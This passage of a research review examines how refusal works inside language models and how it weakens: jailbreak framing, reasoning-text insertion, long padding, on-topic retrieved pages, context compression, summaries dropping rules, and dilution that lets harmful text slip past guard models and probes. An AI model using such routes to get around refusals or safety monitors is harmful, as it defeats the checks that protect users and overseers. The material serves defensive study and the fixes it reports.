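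He then copied only the part of the activations that lay within the k most important moral directions, and calculated

R(k) = change from the partial copy / change from the full copy

If refusal depended on moral content broadly, R(k) should keep rising as k grows. It did for moral judgement but not for refusal.

| Moral directions copied (k) | R(k) for refusal | R(k) for moral judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
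| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Copying only a harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, which is about where the refusal column levels off. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal and makes little use of the wider moral content, even though that content is available and affects the model's moral judgements.

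About three-quarters of the effect on refusal in this experiment came from outside the 16 moral directions, and the harm direction alone accounted for only a third. Most of what moved the model towards or away from refusal is still unidentified. Saying that refusal depends on harm therefore describes which moral information matters better than it describes everything that affects refusal.

The sample is also small. The refusal results combine 42 pairs, 23 from an initial run and 19 from a replication. The direct comparison of refusal with judgement gave a difference of 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. His stronger evidence is that refusal levelled off in both runs, and that the interval for its final value, 0.13 to 0.41, lies below judgement's 0.66.

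These measurements describe changes inside the model, not refusals in its replies. OLMo-3 is an unusual model for studying refusal because it refused at most about 17% of requests at any level of a series graded by how harmful the intent was. A separate experiment suggests that judgement and refusal may not be fully independent. When Reblitz-Richardson suppressed the judgement direction, refusal of a standard set of harmful requests rose from 62% to 74%, while suppressing random directions had no effect. He leaves open whether moral judgement affects refusal or the direction lies close to something else that does.

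Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained with SFT and DPO, gave a different result. Copying its moral directions at layer 12 reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while a single harm direction reproduced 0.59. Refusal in Llama seems to depend on much broader moral content. At layer 12, OLMo-3's figures were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, much closer together than at layer 16, the layer used in the main experiment. The choice of layer affects how separate refusal and judgement look in OLMo-3, but the two models' refusal figures still differ greatly at layer 12.

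Qwen2.5-7B fell in between. Its refusal figure of 0.54 was above the 0.38 for harm alone, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether refusal used moral content as broadly as judgement did. The comparison also can't identify what caused these differences, because the models differed in pretraining data, design and post-training.

In reasoning models, the decision to refuse may still change after the prompt ends. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Arguments that a harmless request was harmful led to refusal in all seven cases he tried, and arguments that a harmful request was harmless led to compliance in six of ten. Framing could therefore affect the decision both as the model processes the prompt and through the reasoning it then writes.

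### Similar harm signals, uneven refusal across languages

Translating a request leaves its intent unchanged, so it is a clean test of whether the harm signal and refusal change together. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) examined the released version of Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They translated 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and computed a harm direction for each language.

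In the middle of the network, these harm directions were nearly the same across languages, with an average cosine of 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer and grew much larger in the late layers. This agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found in other models.

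Models often refuse less reliably in languages with less training data. Kompella and Mahajan saw this in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with an average of 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. They argue that a failure to detect harm doesn't explain the gap, because the harm direction hardly depends on the language. They point instead to the model's design, which sends each token through only a few of many small networks called experts. In a middle layer of Sarvam-30B, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. In the last layer, at most two were. A harm signal shared by all the languages may therefore reach the output through different parts of the model depending on the language, and safety training may have affected some of those parts less.

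Two languages can share a harm direction without having equally strong signals. The average difference between harmful and harmless prompts had a length of 37.4 in English and between 22 and 25 in the Indian languages, and a probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered in the Indian languages, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of those harmful prompts. This shows that the harm signal can cause refusal, but we would also expect this result if the signal had originally been too weak in those languages. The study is therefore better evidence that harm is recognisable in all six languages than that the signal is equally strong in each.

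### Harm or alarming words

A signal that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones might track the harm or the words that usually come with it. Zhang and colleagues, who found that a single unrelated alarming word can raise refusal, added either an alarming word or a neutral one to the same prompts and compared the models' activations just before the reply. Different alarming words shifted the activations in much the same direction. In the model they studied most closely, words and prompts not used to find this direction produced a shift along it in 95% of cases. Adding the direction to the activations for harmful prompts, without an extra word, raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points across the eight models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that part of safety behaviour depends on wording rather than on the request.

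By contrast, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* varied harm and alarming wording separately in small models and found that harm influenced refusal more than the wording did.

Probes cannot easily settle the dispute, because they may also rely on wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes on harmful prompts and on harmless versions with the same structure. In one comparison, accuracy fell from at least 99% on the harmful prompts to between 18% and 37% on the harmless versions. The probe still labelled most of the harmless versions malicious because it had learned typical phrasing and trigger words. Even punctuation can mislead a probe. Llorente-Saguer had to strip it from the ends of his prompts because nearly all the harmful ones ended in a full stop and most of the harmless ones did not.

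He also found that the direction a researcher finds depends partly on the method. In the four chat models, he computed one harm direction from the words of the prompt and another from its last token, at the same layer. The two were about 73 degrees apart, although both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. A model may therefore have no single "harm direction", and a small cosine between harm and refusal partly reflects where researchers measured each.

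The narrow harm signal in OLMo-3 might represent the purpose of the request, the presence of alarming words, or both. Reblitz-Richardson matched the wording of his pairs closely, but a word such as "embezzle" still appears in only one of the two requests. The harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues is uncertain in the same way, though its effect on the model's answers about harm suggests that it involves more than vocabulary. A direct test would compare the word-based direction with the harmfulness direction in the same model, using harmful requests that contain no alarming words.

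### How framing could weaken refusal

These studies suggest that a framing could get a model to comply in two ways. It could weaken the harm signal, or it could leave that signal strong but stop it from leading to refusal. Suppose a model refuses to write a forged sick note but writes one as part of a story. If the harm signal is equally strong in both cases, the model still represents the request as harmful, and a detector based on that signal could catch it. If the story weakens the signal, the detector would probably miss the request, and training would have to improve how well the model recognizes what the text could be used for.

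Jailbreaks can probably succeed whether or not they suppress the model's harm signal. Zhao and colleagues found jailbreak prompts that left this signal strong, while *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harm and refusal directions before the model starts writing. *HARC* proposes fine-tuning that ties the two directions together. This should help most when the harm signal survives the framing, because a stronger connection can trigger refusal only if the signal is present.

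When the harm signal is strong but the model does not refuse, either of Wei and colleagues' hypotheses, competing objectives or mismatched generalisation, could explain the failure. A weak signal suggests instead that the model understands the words but does not infer what the answer would achieve.

RLHF puts little pressure on a model to base refusal on everything it has learned about right and wrong. If two models respond alike to the training prompts, they earn the same reward, even if one refuses because of a narrow harm signal and the other uses broader moral content. The two models could still respond differently to a new framing that hides the usual signs of harm but leaves the wrong recognisable. This would explain why refusal can be fragile in a model that makes sound moral judgements, but it is an inference. Reblitz-Richardson tracked refusal through training without varying the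 framing, and Zhao and colleagues studied jailbreaks in finished models, so neither study shows how RLHF changes what refusal depends on under different framings.

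## How refusal changes when harmless text surrounds a request

The harmless text around a request can be unrelated to it or share its subject. For example, a pupil who asks for a forged sick note could paste in his geography homework or an article about school attendance. Experiments that separate the two kinds suggest that the difference matters. Most models still respond safely to an openly harmful request surrounded by tens of thousands of tokens of unrelated text, but a single page on the same subject can make some of them noticeably less safe.

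### Long documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first benchmarks to test safety with long documents. Its 1,543 cases cover seven categories of safety issue and six kinds of task, and the documents average 5,424 words. GPT-4o scored 73.7% for safety in a short-context version of the test and 40.4% in the long-context version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 94.0% to 76.8%. Both were commercial models, tested as released, and newer ones have since replaced them.

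The two scores are not directly comparable. The long score counts a case as safe only if the model answers safely in two layouts of the same material, while the short score requires only one safe answer. The stricter standard alone lowers the score, as it does for Wang and colleagues' scores by intent. If GPT-4o had a 73.7% chance of answering safely in each layout, and its failures in the two layouts were independent, its long score would be 0.737², or about 54%.

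We can also work backwards from the long score, s, to the share of all long-context answers that were safe. That share is at least s, which would mean that the model always failed in both layouts or in neither. It is at most

(1 + s) / 2

which would mean that the model never failed in both. For GPT-4o the range is 40.4% to 70.2%, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it is 76.8% to 88.4%. So GPT-4o's safety per answer fell by between 3.5 and 33.3 points, and Claude's by between 5.6 and 17.2 points.

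The smallest of these drops are unlikely, because a case that fails in one layout will often fail in the other too. If the layouts were equally hard and the failures independent, the share of safe answers in each layout would be √s, which gives drops of about 10 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Claude. The real drops were probably at least that large, but GPT-4o's may have been much smaller than the published 33 points.

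Lu and colleagues also compared requests with no context, random text, irrelevant text and relevant text. They concluded that relevant text and longer inputs can both make unsafe answers more likely. GPT-4o became less safe with even a short relevant text, while Llama 3.1 became steadily less safe as the text grew longer. Subject matter and length can therefore both contribute to a fall in safety on long documents, and how much each contributes differs between models.

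### Openly stated requests in unrelated text

A later study, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), better isolates the effect of unrelated text. Its control condition placed 100 harmful requests, each stated openly and in full, in unrelated text from books. The study tested 15 models as released, and the table gives the percentage of safe responses for some of them.

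| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| Average of all 15 | 100% | 96% | 95% |

Gemini 3 Flash accounts for much of the fall in the average. The other 14 models averaged 97% at 64,000 tokens, and none scored below 91%. Gemini 3 Pro, from the same developer, lost only four points, so a long stretch of unrelated text can affect even closely related models differently.

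These figures may understate how much refusal weakened. A judge model graded each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and every response below 5 counted as safe, including partly harmful ones. A response would also have counted as safe if the model overlooked the request. That may have happened, because GPT-OSS-20B handled 95% of comparable harmless requests correctly without the added text but only 75% when they were placed within 64,000 tokens of it.

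Safety was much lower when models had to infer the harmful aim from the text, though more reasoning effort helped.

### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as web search. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four agents harmful tasks with simulated tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. In the main test, the padding was random tokens placed after the task. They used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that an agent without padding would rarely fail for lack of ability. They tested the models through commercial services, with whatever training and filters the providers had applied.

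Padding affected the four models' refusals differently. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. At 200,000 tokens, its refusal rate was about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but half the original rate according to the results section, which would be about 40%. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks throughout, and its rate did not fall, though the researchers stopped at 150,000 tokens because it could not handle 200,000. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding, then more often as it neared its maximum input length.

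A higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean a model is more cautious. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. They also could not tell the models' own refusals from those caused by providers' filters. Grok 4 Fast sometimes refused harmless tasks too.

Harm scores are hard to interpret because the agents also became less able to complete tasks as the context grew. The study scored each run by how much of the task the agent completed. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of context and reached zero at 200,000. At that length, the agent poses little danger even if it has stopped refusing, because it cannot complete the task.

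GPT-4.1-nano's results allow a rough estimate of how much each change contributed. Its score on harmless tasks halved, from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of the original. The rise in refusals cut the share of harmful tasks it was willing to do from 95% to 60%. If refused tasks earned nothing and its ability on the rest also halved, its harm score would fall to

(0.60 / 0.95) × 0.5 ≈ 0.32

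of the original, which is close to the observed third. On these assumptions, lost ability reduced the harm score more than refusal did. The estimate is only approximate, since an agent that refused partway through a task could still earn credit for earlier steps.

Such late refusals are a problem because an agent may already have gathered information or used a tool before it refuses. They were a small share of refusals overall, but that share grew with long padding, especially in Grok 4 Fast.

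The study also compared kinds of padding. GPT-4.1-nano completed the largest share of the harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction, followed by text on related subjects, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Related text therefore did not make this agent more harmful than unrelated fiction did. But completion scores depend on ability as well as refusal, and the researchers had chosen the related text to avoid giving hints about the tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task.

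### Documents on the same subject

Prompts often contain text related to the user's question because many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up passages that match the question and adds them to the prompt. If someone asks a harmful question, the passages will usually be about the same subject, even when nothing in them is harmful.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used a guard model to judge the answers. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them. The rate was still 7.9% when the paragraphs included none that two other checks both judged unsafe, so harmful passages explain only part of the increase. With harmless paragraphs, the rate for Llama 2 7B, whose training included RLHF, rose from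 0.3% to 7.8%, and the rate for GPT-4o rose from 3.6% to 11.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Adding one paragraph could change a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to produce more unsafe answers. An and colleagues read some of these answers and found that models sometimes used harmless information for harmful purposes. In one case, a model used a passage on how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. Models also added harmful details from their own knowledge, despite instructions in the prompt to use only the documents.

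A low rate of unsafe answers did not always mean that a model was cautious. Gemma 7B's rate fell from 3.4% to 2.2% with harmless paragraphs, but the model also used documents poorly. It answered only 42.5% of a set of harmless questions correctly and refused 22.2% of them, while most other models refused fewer than 5%.

The prompt with documents also set a different task, because it asked the model to answer from sources rather than directly. An and colleagues suggest that safety training may not have covered this task, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation. But without a test using unrelated documents, their main comparison cannot separate the effect of the documents' subject from that of the new task.

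The same uncertainty affects *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which compares five models with and without search. The paper is useful here mainly because it covers models with different training. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models on two sets of harmful requests, without search and with access to Wikipedia.

| Model and reported training | First set, without and with search | Second set, without and with search |
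| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B (SFT and RLHF) | 98%, 79% | 88%, 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini (RLHF) | 96%, 85% | 75%, 68% |
| Qwen2.5 3B (SFT and DPO) | 96%, 68% | 90%, 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (DPO and rejection sampling) | 98%, 86% | 82%, 65% |

Rejection sampling here means generating several answers and training on the best. Refusal fell in every case, so the weakness is not specific to RLHF or DPO. The size of the fall is weak evidence of which method is better, because the models also differ in their data and design.

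Yu and colleagues argue that the drop in refusals is largely independent of what the agent retrieves, since searching more deeply or more accurately made little difference. But the agent was still searching for text relevant to the request, so these tests do not show how unrelated text would affect refusals. The paper also reports that safety instructions failed to prevent the drop, though its figures only partly support this claim. On the first set, an added safety instruction raised Llama's refusal rate with Wikipedia from 86% to 97%, almost its original level, but the same instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 85% to 76%.

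### Separating the subject from the task

Two studies from 2026 kept a document-based task but varied the documents. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with random harmless documents, with documents on the same subject that did not contain the answer, and with a set of documents that contained it. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the expected harmful answer.

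| Model | No documents | Random documents | Same subject, no answer | Answer included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 2% | 9% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 0.3% | 4% | 41% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26% | 1% | 19% | 91% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10% | 3% | 13% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 2% | 17% | 83% |

Adding random documents made all five models safer, both by this measure and when three guard models judged the answers for harm. If added text weakened refusal merely by making the prompt longer, these models should have become less safe. However, much of the improvement came from a different kind of refusal. Phi-4 declined one question because the subject was dangerous, but when given documents about gardening, it declined because the documents did not contain the answer. That reply is safe, but Phi-4 would also give it to a harmless question that the documents did not cover,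 so it is poor evidence that the model recognised the harm.

Documents that contained the answer led to the most unsafe responses in every model. On-topic documents without the answer had less consistent effects. The guard models rated Gemma, Llama and Ministral about as safe as they were without documents, or safer, and Phi-4 slightly less safe. Only Qwen2.5 7B became clearly more harmful. On one question about a chemical agent, Qwen refused when given no documents. With on-topic documents, it said they lacked the answer, then gave harmful information that was not in them. With random documents, it said only that the answer was missing.

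In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that all eight open models they tested gave more harmful answers when a harmful request came with a web page on the same subject than when it came with an off-topic page or no page. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. The average was 2.66 with an on-topic page, 1.72 with an off-topic page and 1.80 without a page.

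Some of the on-topic pages encouraged or explained the harmful act, so that average does not measure the effect of harmless text alone. A better test uses only the pages that opposed the act, such as safety warnings. With these, the average was 2.25, still 0.45 above the average without a page. Seven of the eight models gave more harmful answers, though the increase was statistically reliable in only five. When Nawal and colleagues repeated the comparison with off-topic pages, the average was 0.10 below the average without a page.

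The warning pages often lacked the harmful details in the answers, so the models must have supplied them from their own knowledge. Hiding the words specific to the subject made the models refuse again, even though the page still argued against the act. This suggests that a page's subject can affect refusal more than its message does. For example, a warning against forging sick notes could make a model more likely to forge one when asked.

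The instructions may have made off-topic pages look safer than other unrelated text. The prompt told the model to base its answer on the page, so a model given an irrelevant page could decline for lack of information, as Phi-4 did with the gardening documents. Models in Fu and colleagues' test could not decline for this reason, because the added text contained the whole request. Unrelated text slightly reduced safety on average in that test.

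Stronger safety training seems to reduce the effect of related pages without removing it. Nawal and colleagues repeated the test with warning pages on six closed models, and all six gave more harmful answers with a page than without one. The increase was below 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a page, the first three refused nearly all the requests, so even a small increase means they refused somewhat fewer, but they still refused most of them.

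In the open models, average harmfulness fell from 2.66 to 2.44 when the model fetched the page in a turn before the harmful request.

### When a system compresses the context

Long inputs take a lot of compute to process, so some systems shorten them. One method uses an encoder, a separate network that turns text into a compact set of vectors (lists of numbers), which the language model takes as input instead of the original tokens. Developers train these encoders to preserve the meaning of the text, usually without safety data.

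Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested whether compression that preserves a request's meaning also preserves the model's refusal. They compressed entire requests, so the language model never received the original words, and had another model judge whether each reply was a refusal. The main test used 156 harmful prompts, and they also report results for HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

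| Model | Main test, original and compressed | HarmBench, original and compressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 97%, 86% | 99%, 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 96%, 37% | 84%, 48% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 63%, 11% | 58%, 17% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 21%, 9% | 29%, 24% |

Refusal fell in every model, including Llama 2 (RLHF) and Llama 3.1 (SFT and DPO). The two Llama models used different encoders, so the gap between them does not show that RLHF preserves refusal better than SFT and DPO. The models refused almost no harmless prompts before compression, so compression did not lower that rate.

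This result fits the mismatched generalisation hypothesis. The language model can recover a request from the vectors, but its safety training used ordinary text. In the two models whose internal activity Nguyen and Lin measured, compression also sharply reduced the signal associated with refusal. They then added a refusal signal to the compressed input, using a classifier to concentrate it where the input seemed harmful. Refusal returned to nearly its original level, so the models had not lost their ability to refuse.

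The experiment is a stress test under conditions that differ from typical use. Systems that compress context usually compress a long document and leave the user's request as ordinary text, so the model receives the most important part in its original wording. All four models were also small and fairly old, and the study counted refusals rather than harmful answers.

Many agents also shorten their context by writing a summary of the work so far and continuing from that. A summary can leave out a rule that exists only in the conversation, though it cannot erase the changes safety training made to the model's weights. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined programming tasks whose opening message contained three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In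 real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agents in this study kept their system prompt after each summary, so a safety instruction placed there would remain, while one a user gave during the conversation could disappear.

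## How harmless text draws attention from harmful text

When someone pads a harmful request with unrelated text, the request makes up a smaller part of the input and loses influence. This effect, called dilution, could arise because language models combine information from different tokens through attention, which divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens.

### A fixed total

Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, often 32. A head lets a token collect information from the tokens before it, with a weight for each one. For the last token of an input with n tokens, the head computes a relevance score sᵢ for every token i and turns the scores into weights:

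αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The weights always add up to 1, so each added token takes some weight from the others, however irrelevant it is.

Suppose an input contains 50 harmful tokens, and a head gives each of them 20 times the weight of a harmless token. In an input of 250 tokens, the harmful part receives

(50 × 20) / (50 × 20 + 200) ≈ 83%

of the head's attention. In an input of 32,000 tokens, it receives

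(50 × 20) / (50 × 20 + 31,950) ≈ 3%

The head still scores every harmful token far above every harmless one, but there are now 31,950 harmless tokens. How much the harmful tokens' share of attention falls depends on the size of that gap in scores.

| Weight of a harmful token relative to a harmless one | Share in 250 tokens | Share in 32,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 83% | 3% |
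| 2,000 | 99.8% | 76% |

These numbers are invented, and a model need not behave like the middle row. A weight 20 times as large corresponds to a score about 3 higher. A score about 6.5 higher would keep half the attention on the harmful part of the long input. A model could learn to produce differences that large if its training included harmful text inside long documents.

### Filler compared with repetition

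The most detailed test of dilution used guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 open guards, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations. Most of the guards are language models fine-tuned to classify text, so the results are not direct evidence about RLHF or refusal.

The researchers discarded any English Wikipedia text that a set of guards labelled unsafe. They then inserted passages from 17 safety benchmarks into the remaining text, at one of five positions, to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words.

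Adding filler makes the harmful share smaller and the input longer. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues also made inputs of the same lengths that contained only copies of a harmful passage. The table shows how often the 13 guards detected the harm, using the strict setting for guards that had two settings.

| Text around the harmful passage | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words |
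| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless filler | 76% | 25% |
| Copies of the passage | 85% | 68% |

Detection fell by 51 points with filler and 18 points with repetition, so most of the loss seems to come from dilution. But the repeated inputs also contain far more harmful text in total, and a guard that misses one copy may detect another. The 18 points could therefore understate how much length alone would affect the detection of a single passage.

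The guards' accuracy on harmless passages changed by only 1.3 points on average. Their detection of harmful passages fell by very different amounts. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, from OpenAI, detected 84% of the harmful passages in the shortest inputs and 69% in the longest, while WildGuard's rate fell from 86% to 0.1%. Part of WildGuard's drop came from its failure to produce a readable label for about 40% of the longest inputs, which counted as errors.

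Detection by six of the guards also fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was conversation, computer code or Chinese text, so the drop was not specific to Wikipedia text. In prompts of 16,384 words, detection was 31 points higher for harmful passages at the beginning or end than for those in between. The harmful share of the prompt is the same wherever the passage is, so the numbers of harmful and harmless tokens alone cannot explain this difference.

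### From attention to the decision

Chen and colleagues then measured how much attention the last token of the input gave to the harmful passage in six of the guards, averaged over all heads and layers. A guard computes its label from this token. Between the shortest and longest inputs, attention to the passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. Attention to the filler grew, while attention to the guard's own instructions and formatting fell only a little in most models. When the input consisted of repeated copies of the harmful passage, attention to harmful text rose with length.

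The next measure was the guard's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". A guard labels an input unsafe when this difference is positive. Filler reduced the average difference in all six guards, and in several of them the difference fell below zero for many harmful inputs. Repetition did not consistently reduce it. The smaller loss of detection in the repetition test therefore probably has a cause other than lost attention, such as inputs too long for a guard to handle.

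Attention and detection both fall as inputs get longer, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Chen and colleagues accounted for this with partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together once the part of each that length predicts is removed. They calculated these from 48 averages, one for each of six guards at each of eight lengths.

| Link | Partial correlation |
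| --- | --- |
| Attention and score difference | 0.65 |
| Score difference and detection | 0.83 |
| Attention and detection | 0.56 |

The 0.83 is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the score difference almost determines the label. The 0.56 is more informative. Its square is about 0.31, so attention accounts for roughly a third of the variation in detection that length does not explain. Some of that share may come from differences between the guards, since there were only six.

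Chen and colleagues got better evidence of cause by hiding parts of the input. In inputs of at least 8,192 words, the six guards detected 48% of the harmful passages. Detection rose to 70% when only the passage and the guard's formatting were left visible, and fell to 24% when the same amount of random filler was left visible instead of the passage. Shortening the input therefore helped only if the harmful part remained. The 24% also suggests that some detections in the full inputs would have happened without the harmful passage, or that other tokens had already picked up information from it.

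A second intervention increased attention to the harmful passage directly. The researchers chose the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured harmful passages, multiplied their attention weights on the passage by two, four or eight, and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

Attention in the chosen heads therefore has a modest effect on the decision. Multiplying that attention by eight more than offsets the average loss, but this recovered only 6 points, compared with 22 from hiding the filler. The intervention changed only a few heads, and only at the last token. The rest of the loss may arise in other heads, or earlier, as information passes among the tokens in between.

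### Why attention fell less than in the example

The harmful share fell by a factor of about 27 in the invented example, compared with three to five in the guards. One reason is that the example has a single head, while the guards' figures are averages over heads that attend to very different things. In the shortest inputs, the top 5% of heads supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention on the harmful passage. Even in the longest inputs, the top heads gave it between 3% and 15% of their attention on average, although a 100-word passage would be only 0.3% of the text.

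A few selective heads can make a large difference to an average. If 95 of 100 heads treat all tokens alike, as in the first row of the table of invented shares, and the other five behave like those in the last row, the average attention of all 100 heads to the harmful part falls from 24% to about 4%, a factor of six.

The measurements suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In that example, the five selective heads supply 21% of the attention on the harmful part in the short input and 96% in the long one, because the other heads lose nearly all of theirs. In the guards, the top 5% of heads supplied between 34% and 51% in the longest inputs, similar to their share in the shortest. Many other heads must therefore have kept some preference for the harmful passage. Position may also have helped, since some passages were at the end of the text, close to the token that determines the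 label.

The selective heads were already present before the guards were trained. Chen and colleagues compared each guard with the model it was built from and found that the heads ranked similarly in both by attention to harmful passages. But this attention was more concentrated in the guards. In the longest inputs, the top 5% of heads accounted for a share of it that was 8 to 20 percentage points larger than in the original models.

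### Checking in chunks and sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues tried two fixes that need no further training. The simpler one splits a long input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each, and labels the whole input unsafe if any chunk is. This limits the harmless text that can draw attention from a harmful passage to a few hundred words.

The other repair sharpens attention in the selective heads by dividing their scores by a number τ below 1 before computing the weights. This raises the ratio between any two weights to the power 1/τ. With τ = 0.5, a harmful token goes from 20 times the weight of a harmless one to 400 times, and in the 32,000-token example the harmful share rises from 3% to 38%. Unlike the multiplication experiment, sharpening works without anyone knowing where the harmful passage is, but it relies on the heads already ranking that passage highest. It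 would make matters worse in a head that ranked something else higher.

Both repairs ran only on inputs the guard had first labelled safe, and their settings depended on the text's length and whether it was a prompt or a reply. The table gives the averages for six guards. The F1 score combines the share of harmful inputs a guard detects with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| | No repair | Chunks | Sharpening |
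| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 score, all lengths | 65% | 82% | 76% |
| False alarms on harmless inputs | 17% | 29% | 22% |
| Tokens processed at 32,768 words | 1× | 2.9× | 1.8× |

Across this and four other sets of long inputs, chunking raised the main scores by an average of 22 points and sharpening raised them by 13. The gains varied widely. Chunking added 40 points for two of Nvidia's guards but nothing for PolyGuard, which was already fairly reliable on long text.

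False alarms are a predictable cost of chunking. If a guard wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability f, independently of the others, it flags a harmless input of N chunks with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

At f = 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 47% for 64 chunks and 99% for 512. The measured rates for the longest inputs were lower, at 35% with 64 chunks and 75% with 512. But the researchers had already removed Wikipedia text that guards flagged as suspicious, so ordinary documents might cause more false alarms. Sharpening did better, lowering the false alarm rate on two sets of long replies and raising the F1 score by 15 to 20 points. Its main drawback is that it requires access to the guard's internal computations, which users of a closed model don't have.

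Google DeepMind had the same problem with probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the three probes below only on short inputs, then tested them on requests placed in large amounts of computer code. They also compared the probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the same text.

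| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe averaging over all tokens | 14% | 99% |
| Probe with attention over all tokens | 10% | 88% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring ten-token window | 9% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% |

The first two probes combine scores from the whole input, so harmless tokens lower the result. The third also uses attention, but only within each window, and takes the maximum over windows. Harmless text in other windows cannot lower that maximum, but it can raise it by chance. This probe flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs, while the probe that applied attention to the whole input flagged none.

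This probe's success shows that Gemini's activations still contained information about the harm in long inputs. The other probes lost that information when they combined the tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not miss more attacks in long inputs than in short ones, while the smaller Flash Lite missed many more, so a capable enough model seems able to avoid most of the effect.

### Finding harmful sentences in a list

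Detection can also weaken in general chat models not trained specifically as guards. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave numbered lists of sentences to the released chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. To test dilution, they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200.

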